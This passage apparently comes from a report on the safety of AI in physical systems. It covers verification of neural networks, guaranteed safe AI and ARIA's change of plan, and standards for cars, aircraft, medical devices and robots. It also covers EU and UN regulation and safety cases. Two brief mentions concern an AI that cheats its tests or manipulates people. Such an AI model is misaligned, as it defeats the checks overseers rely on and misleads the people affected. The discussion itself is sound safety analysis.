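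Another set uses an image generator whose five inputs are the distance to a vehicle ahead and four numbers that control the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance using the generated picture, and the verifier has to show that the estimate stays close to the true value. α,β-CROWN proved this for 8 of the 21 questions and refuted it for 12. This property is closer to what a carmaker needs to know, but a proof covers only the pictures that the generator can produce, and the generator is itself a learned component.

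Verification is more useful when a network works with measurements, as in ACAS Xu. One set of 12 problems concerns networks with two to six inputs that mark out a safe set for a controlled machine, much like the recoverable set on which a guard relies. The best tools solved all 12, proving six properties and refuting six. Another set concerns the stability of a controller for a small drone, and the best tools proved 68 of its 80 properties and refuted the other 12. However, the drone in this set moves in only two dimensions, and a second neural network approximates its motion, so a real drone in a gust of wind may behave differently.

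### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building whole AI systems around proofs of this kind. Such a system needs a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the AI meets the specification, provided the world model is right. In the drone example, the world model is the approximate formula for the drone's motion, and the specification is the stability requirement.

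The specification can limit the probability of harm rather than rule harm out altogether. Martinez Suñe, a researcher in formal verification, made this point in reply to the charge that advocates expect to prove failure rates of 0%. Suppose a verifier proves that the probability of harm is at most 10⁻⁹ per hour according to the world model. The true risk is then at most 10⁻⁹ plus the chance that reality departs from the model during that hour. If reality departs from the model once in 100,000 hours, that chance is 10,000 times the proven limit. To show that departures are rarer than that, engineers have to observe the world, and they face the same statistical limits as with any other test.

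Critics doubt that anyone can build a good enough world model. The model has to allow for everything that could happen, or the proof may be wrong. But if it allows for too much, the AI can hardly do anything. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by one of the proposal's supporters, names Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds as the most substantive critics.

Suppose a car travelling at 30 mph needs 2.7 seconds to stop. In a model where pedestrians can run in any direction at 5 metres per second, a person could cover about 14 metres in that time, so the car would have to slow down for almost everybody on the pavement. In a model where people stay on the pavement, the car can drive normally, but the proof no longer applies once somebody steps into the road.

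One critic, commenting on the reply, called it "risible" to claim that a model could allow for everything and still be useful. Another asked how anyone could write such a model of human psychology, which a proof would need if the danger is an AI that manipulates people. Experience with conventional systems gives the critics some support. Bloomfield and Rushby write that engineers can in principle check a program against its specification with perfect accuracy, but identifying the right assumptions about the environment is often the hardest and most error-prone part of a project.

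Advocates want to monitor the world model during operation. In *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a British research programme, Ammann proposes tools that warn people when new observations are inconsistent with the model. The critic who used the word "risible" likes monitoring but says a real guarantee would make it pointless. That objection seems weak, because the guarantee depends on the model, which the monitor checks. In practice, though, monitors often miss unfamiliar situations that resemble familiar ones.

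### ARIA's change of plan

The British programme belongs to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* puts the programme's budget at £59 million. Dalrymple directed the programme at first. The original 2024 plan was to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped that this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies the AI's actions.

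Since then ARIA has changed much of the plan. In November 2025 it cancelled the part that would have developed specialised AI systems and moved the £18 million for it to software tools for modelling and proof. ARIA expected general models to acquire most of the necessary skills soon anyway. Its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) quotes Dalrymple as saying every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. In May 2026 Ammann, who had taken over as director, published a new plan that sets aside the gatekeeper aim because timely international agreement on it has become less likely.

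ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects on AI in physical systems, although existing projects will continue until they end. It is now spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove the security of widely used software and hardware. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027, and Ammann still hopes to move on to fields such as energy and medical devices.

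ARIA's stated reasons are the speed of AI progress and the growing threat of cyberattacks, not the difficulty of modelling the physical world. Still, the critics' objection is weakest for software, because programming languages and processor instructions can have exact definitions. Verified software also has a good record. In an earlier programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, attackers tried for a long time to break into systems that included a crewed helicopter. According to Ammann, the verified components, including the operating system core seL4, withstood the attacks.

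### Proofs written by AI

The proof for seL4 took about 20 person-years, although the program has fewer than 10,000 lines. AI can now write computer-checked proofs too. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof produced them for three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. It took up to three days per problem, and people first had to translate the problems into a formal language.

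Nobody has to trust the AI that writes such a proof, because a small, separate program checks every step. Dalrymple adds that requiring a proof makes it harder for an AI to cheat, since a proof has to cover every case, whereas a program that passes its tests may be wrong in cases the tests don't cover.

AI can also write verifiers. Vibecheck, the tool that came second in VNN-COMP 2026, was built over two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. It settled 92% of the questions in the main part of the competition and gave no wrong verdicts there.

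This could remove much of the work of proving that the software in a driverless car's guard meets its specification. AI may also help with the networks themselves. Ammann suggests using it to search for certificates, compact mathematical objects that are hard to find but easy to check, such as the safety margin h in a control barrier function. If a suitable h exists, the machine stays safe, and a checker can confirm this without repeating the search.

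But an AI cannot prove that a perception network never misses a pedestrian if the network sometimes does. A more capable prover could not have proved the 36 refuted claims about traffic signs either, and would only have found the counterexamples sooner. To make such claims true, somebody would have to build a better network.

The specification also remains a problem. People could translate the Olympiad problems because mathematical terms have exact definitions, but nobody has an exact definition of a pedestrian. Ammann expects that as AI produces more of the proofs, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people then have to inspect carefully. An AI agent could probably prove very quickly that the braking guard described earlier always stops in time, but the proof would hold only on roads with at least as much grip as the designers assumed.

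## What standards and laws require

When nobody can prove that a driverless car will never hit a pedestrian, regulators mostly accept some risk and demand evidence that it is small enough. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report from the two main international standards bodies, defines safety as freedom from risk "which is not tolerable". The European Union's machinery regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), defines a safety function as one that helps to eliminate a risk or, "if that is not possible", to reduce it. According to Huneycutt's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), California's DMV issues a permit once it is satisfied that a company's cars pose no "unreasonable risk" of death or injury.

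That letter approved Waymo's plan to carry passengers in more of California, less than three months before the DMV barred the cars from freeways. San Diego's public transport operator had objected that Waymo cars might block its trolley tracks, citing the San Francisco blackout. The state commission's staff set the objection aside because only the DMV judges whether the cars can operate safely on public roads.

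A standard, unlike a law, is usually voluntary. A committee of experts agrees on it, and companies follow it because customers, insurers and courts expect them to. In the EU, companies have another reason to follow a standard that the European Commission has recognised, because they are then presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

### Three standards for road vehicles

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions in a car's electrical and electronic systems, including software bugs. For each hazard, engineers rate the severity of the likely injury (1 to 3), how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous (1 to 4), and how hard the harm is to avoid (1 to 3). A table converts these ratings into a level from A to D, which amounts to adding them up. A total of 7 gives level A and 10 gives level D. Losing the brakes in city traffic scores 3 + 4 + 3 = 10. In a driverless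 car the last rating will often be 3, since nobody is at the wheel to compensate.

At level D, random hardware failures that could cause the hazard should occur less than once in 100 million hours. For software, the standard requires stricter design, review and testing instead of setting a maximum failure rate.

ISO 21448 covers functions that are inadequate even though nothing has malfunctioned, such as a camera that cannot see into low sun. The Tempe crash was largely this kind of failure. Developers improve the function for the dangerous situations they know about, or restrict the system's operational design domain, the conditions it is designed to work in. They then test to find dangerous situations nobody has thought of, and stop when they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

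ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds AI-specific guidance on how to set safety requirements for a learned component, how to choose and check training data, and what to monitor after release. A PAS, or publicly available specification, requires less agreement to publish than a full ISO standard.

| Why the car misses a pedestrian | Main standard |
|---|---|
| A defective chip corrupts the camera image | ISO 26262 |
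| Low sun blinds a camera that works as designed | ISO 21448 |
| The training images show too few people in wheelchairs | ISO/PAS 8800, together with ISO 21448 |

Sorting failures by cause helps engineers decide what to do about each, but accidents often have several causes. In the Cruise crash, the car dragged the pedestrian because of a combination of a tracking error, a mislabelled map and a rule about pulling over. A company that gave each of these to a different team could follow all three standards and still overlook how they combine.

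### Three ways to use AI in a safety system

The ISO/IEC report covers three uses of AI, which can be illustrated with a robot arm that has to stop when somebody comes near. AI could be inside the safety function, as a network that detects people in camera images. It could instead control the arm's ordinary movements, while a conventional light curtain stops the arm whenever somebody breaks a beam. Or AI could be used to write the light curtain's program and play no part once the robot is running.

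AI is hardest to justify inside the safety function itself. According to the report, it is difficult to explain why a machine-learned function behaves as it does and to guarantee its performance. The case is easier to make when a known scientific relationship connects the inputs to the output, because engineers can check the model against it. There is no such relationship for recognising a person in a camera image. A model that keeps learning after its release is even harder to justify, because its behaviour moves away from what the engineers tested. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against using AI to correct faults at any safety integrity level above the lowest.

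The light curtain is a Simplex-type guard, so its safety argument does not depend on the AI that moves the arm. When an AI writes the program, engineers can check it by conventional methods, much as a proof checker checks a proof written by an AI.

The 2024 report only gives information, but its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will contain requirements. Specialists in AI and in functional safety are writing it together, according to ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal*. Its three parts cover requirements, guidance and examples. The German standards body DIN adds in its project listing, *Artificial intelligence*, that engineers are meant to use the requirements alongside the existing safety standards, so TS 22440 won't replace IEC 61508. ISO/IEC records show that the third part was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. For now, companies have advice on using AI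 in safety functions but no general requirements.

### Aircraft

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, classifies AI by how much it leaves to people. EASA (2026) describes four levels:

| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Collects and analyses information, with no link to decisions |
| 1 | Helps a person to understand a situation or decide |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight |
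| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time |

EASA's 2024 guidance covers levels 1 and 2. In November 2025 the agency proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, and in June 2026 it published a proposed third edition of the guidance. Neither is final. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that a second rulemaking proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general specifications to each field of aviation.

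The evidence EASA wants depends on the risk and on how far people rely on the AI. A software tool may need no approval of its own if somebody fully and independently checks its output. But EASA insists that AI must not lower the level of safety expected in aviation. If a learned component's failure could destroy an aircraft, its developers would presumably have to meet the usual limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, which nobody has shown a large neural network to meet.

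### Medical devices

Medical device regulators weigh risk against benefit, so they can approve a learned component that is often wrong. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a program that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a doctor's interpretation. In the trial it detected 87% of the patients who had more than a mild form of the disease. Missing one case in eight would be too many for a last layer of protection on the road, but it is easier to accept in eye screening because patients with a negative result are tested again in a year, and many would otherwise have had no test at all.

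To cover retraining, a manufacturer can also submit a plan to the FDA that describes future changes to a model and the tests each new version must pass. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. This is more permissive than Littlewood's rule of restarting the count after every change, and it works best for errors common enough to show up in the agreed tests.

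A different standard, IEC 60601-1 for electrical medical equipment, covers fail-safe design. It requires that a device pose no unacceptable risk after any single fault. For an insulin pump, that could mean returning to the preset dose when the glucose sensor fails.

### Industrial robots

ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, lets AI plan the movements if safety functions of proven reliability keep them within limits. One such function measures how close people are and stops the robot in time. The distance it has to maintain is roughly

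S = v_person × (t_react + t_stop) + v_robot × t_react + d_stop + margin

where v stands for a speed, t_react for the time the system takes to react, t_stop for the time the robot takes to stop and d_stop for the distance it travels while stopping. Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, the robot moves at 1 metre per second, the system reacts in 0.1 seconds, and the robot stops in another 0.3 seconds over 0.15 metres. With a margin of 0.3 metres for measurement errors and outstretched arms, the distance is 0.64 + 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.3, or about 1.2 metres.

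A company can replace the planning AI without changing this distance. But if a neural network measures how close the person is, the network becomes part of the safety function and needs much stronger evidence.

### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against trusting it too readily, and ignore or reverse its output. They must also be able to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure.

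That last requirement works only if a safe state exists and somebody presses the button in time. A walking robot may fall when it stops, and the Cruise crash happened too fast for a remote assistant to intervene. Article 14 is better suited to slower decisions, such as a doctor's choice to accept or reject a recommended treatment.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings. Developers "may" achieve robustness through redundancy, which "may" include backup or fail-safe plans, so the Act does not strictly require a fail-safe plan. Another article requires developers to reduce the remaining risk until they can judge it acceptable.

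None of these requirements applies yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, and the law firm CMS lists the new dates:

| High-risk AI | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, for example in critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay partly to late technical standards. It also narrows what counts as a safety function. AI performs one if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if it is only for automation, convenience or better performance. AI in a guard would clearly qualify, but the AI whose mistakes the guard has to catch might not if its provider describes its purpose as automation. This makes sense when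 the guard works well, but it gives companies a reason to describe their products in ways that keep them outside the definition.

The Act affects cars and aircraft only indirectly, because EU bodies must take its requirements into account when they write rules for those products. EASA's proposal is one result. The amendment put machinery, including industrial robots, under a similar arrangement. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the Commission must write the AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028.

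The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Manufacturers can certify many machines themselves, but they will need an independent body to assess any machine whose safety functions rely on machine learning that changes its own behaviour. The regulation allows this stricter treatment for machines with a serious potential risk when, for example, methods for assessing the risks of a new technology are uncertain.

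### The United Nations rules for automated driving

In June 2026 a United Nations forum in Geneva adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems. One is Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). It takes effect in a country only once that country writes it into its own law. The law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), thinks the United States almost certainly won't do so. American manufacturers certify their own cars, and federal law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective, which is a poor fit for rules based on judging a whole safety argument.

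The other is a regulation for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. A formal notice by the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object to the draft, Regulation No. 185, which fails if more than a fifth do. It therefore cannot take effect before the end of January 2027, although UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) expected the new rules to enter into force in about a month. The EU already has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022).

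The UN rules require an automated system to drive at least as safely as a competent human driver. Under the draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers explain how they define such a driver, and no single method is presumed better. The choice of method can decide the result, as the Cruise crash shows. A company that compared only the first impact would have found its car no worse than a reasonable driver, but one that included the dragging would have found it much worse.

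In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, welcomed the rules but called them a beginning rather than a "definitive validation of this technology".

### Does any rule demand a guarantee?

A few requirements sound absolute, such as the statement in the January 2026 draft of the global regulation, quoted by Sidley, that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". But the same draft requires the system to reduce the severity of collisions it cannot avoid, and requires manufacturers to show only that the risk is not unreasonable. An older UN regulation on automated lane keeping, reproduced by Lexploria, forbids only collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable".

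The sentence about collisions works better as a rule of conduct than as a guarantee. Laws against dangerous driving also prohibit it without guaranteeing that it won't happen.

The Machinery Regulation similarly requires that a machine that changes its own behaviour not act outside its defined task and movement space. A conventional guard can almost ensure that the machine stays within its movement space, as a geofence does for a drone. Where current technology cannot fully meet a requirement, the regulation requires manufacturers to come as close as possible.

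Even aviation's rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe leaves combinations of failures to probability.

Where a rule does contain a number, the number isn't zero. The EU's 2022 rules for automated vehicles suggest 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indication of acceptable risk, and let manufacturers use another measure if they can justify it. That is two and a half times stricter than the American human rate calculated earlier, and 100 times looser than the aviation limit for one catastrophic failure condition. If a car's AI makes one potentially fatal error in 1,000 hours, its last layer could fail once in

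10⁻³ ÷ 10⁻⁷ = 10,000 demands

This happens to be the best figure that Britain's nuclear regulator thinks anyone can justify for a single computer-based system.

### What a safety case contains

The UN rules set few numerical requirements, so they rely mostly on the safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. British regulators made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988. According to a UN session report on GlobalAutoRegs, the new driving rules rely on the safety case, the company's safety management and monitoring in service more than on tests with a pass mark.

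According to Sidley, the safety case in the UN draft consists of claims, arguments and evidence. The manufacturer must define its safety objectives, identify the hazards and show how it has dealt with them. It must also show that it has tested the system enough for its operational design domain, which includes the types of road, weather, light and traffic. The remaining risk must not be unreasonable. If the manufacturer relies on simulation, it must show that the simulator is credible. Authorities can audit the company or order more tests.

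The braking guard described earlier would need a small safety case of its own. The main claim might be that the car always stops before a stationary obstacle on a dry road at up to 56 mph. Four further claims support it:

- The sensors detect every such obstacle at least 65 metres away. The evidence could be track tests.
- The brakes act within half a second and slow the car by 6 metres per second squared. Brake tests and maintenance records could show this.
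- The software brakes in time if the first two claims are true. A mathematical proof could establish this.
- The car slows down beforehand when the road is not dry. This needs evidence about whatever detects a wet road.

The argument also has to show that these four claims are enough, so five things could be wrong. If an assessor is 95% sure of each, the combined doubt could be as high as 5 × 5% = 25%. The proof removes nearly all the doubt about one of the five but doesn't reduce the doubt about the others. The fourth claim would probably be the weakest, because it may depend on a learned component.

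### Arguing towards a fixed conclusion

The main criticism of safety cases is that the people who write them already know what they have to conclude. Leveson has argued that engineers whose job is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and would learn more by trying to show that it is dangerous.

The best-known example of a flawed safety case is that of the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The type had received a safety case shortly before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the safety case had missed the danger. The people who wrote it had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for decades, and they had left open more than 40% of the hazards they listed. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but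 rename them "risk cases" to encourage a different attitude.

Supporters reply that somebody else can challenge the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend recording "defeaters", specific reasons why a claim might be false, and answering each one. For the braking guard, a defeater might be that wet leaves reduce grip on an otherwise dry road. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products that Koopman helped to write, requires an independent assessment. The UN draft requires external as well as internal audits.

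Assessors can struggle to be independent, because the company usually knows far more about its product than they do. When the FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX, Boeing employees did much of the work for the agency, and important FAA officials did not know how powerful Boeing had made MCAS, the plane's new flight-control software.

UL 4600 asks companies to attach measurable limits to the claims in a safety case, so that a company has to reconsider a claim when operating data contradict it. Suppose Waymo's safety case had claimed that its cars would enter closed freeway lanes no more than once a month on average. If that were true, four or more incidents in one month would happen by chance only about 2% of the time, so four would be a sensible trigger for a review. The cars entered closed lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November 2026. Such a limit could have triggered a review before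 California's order if the company had counted the incidents honestly and acted on the result.

It takes much longer to collect enough data to correct a claim about deaths. Waymo's cars drive about 50 million miles in three months, or 2 million hours at 25 mph. At the EU's indicative rate of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, the expected number of deaths involving them over that period would be 0.2. If the true rate were five times higher, the expected number would be one, and there would be a 37% chance of seeing none. A mistaken claim about the worst kinds of harm could therefore go uncorrected for many months of operation unless an assessor found the mistake before release.
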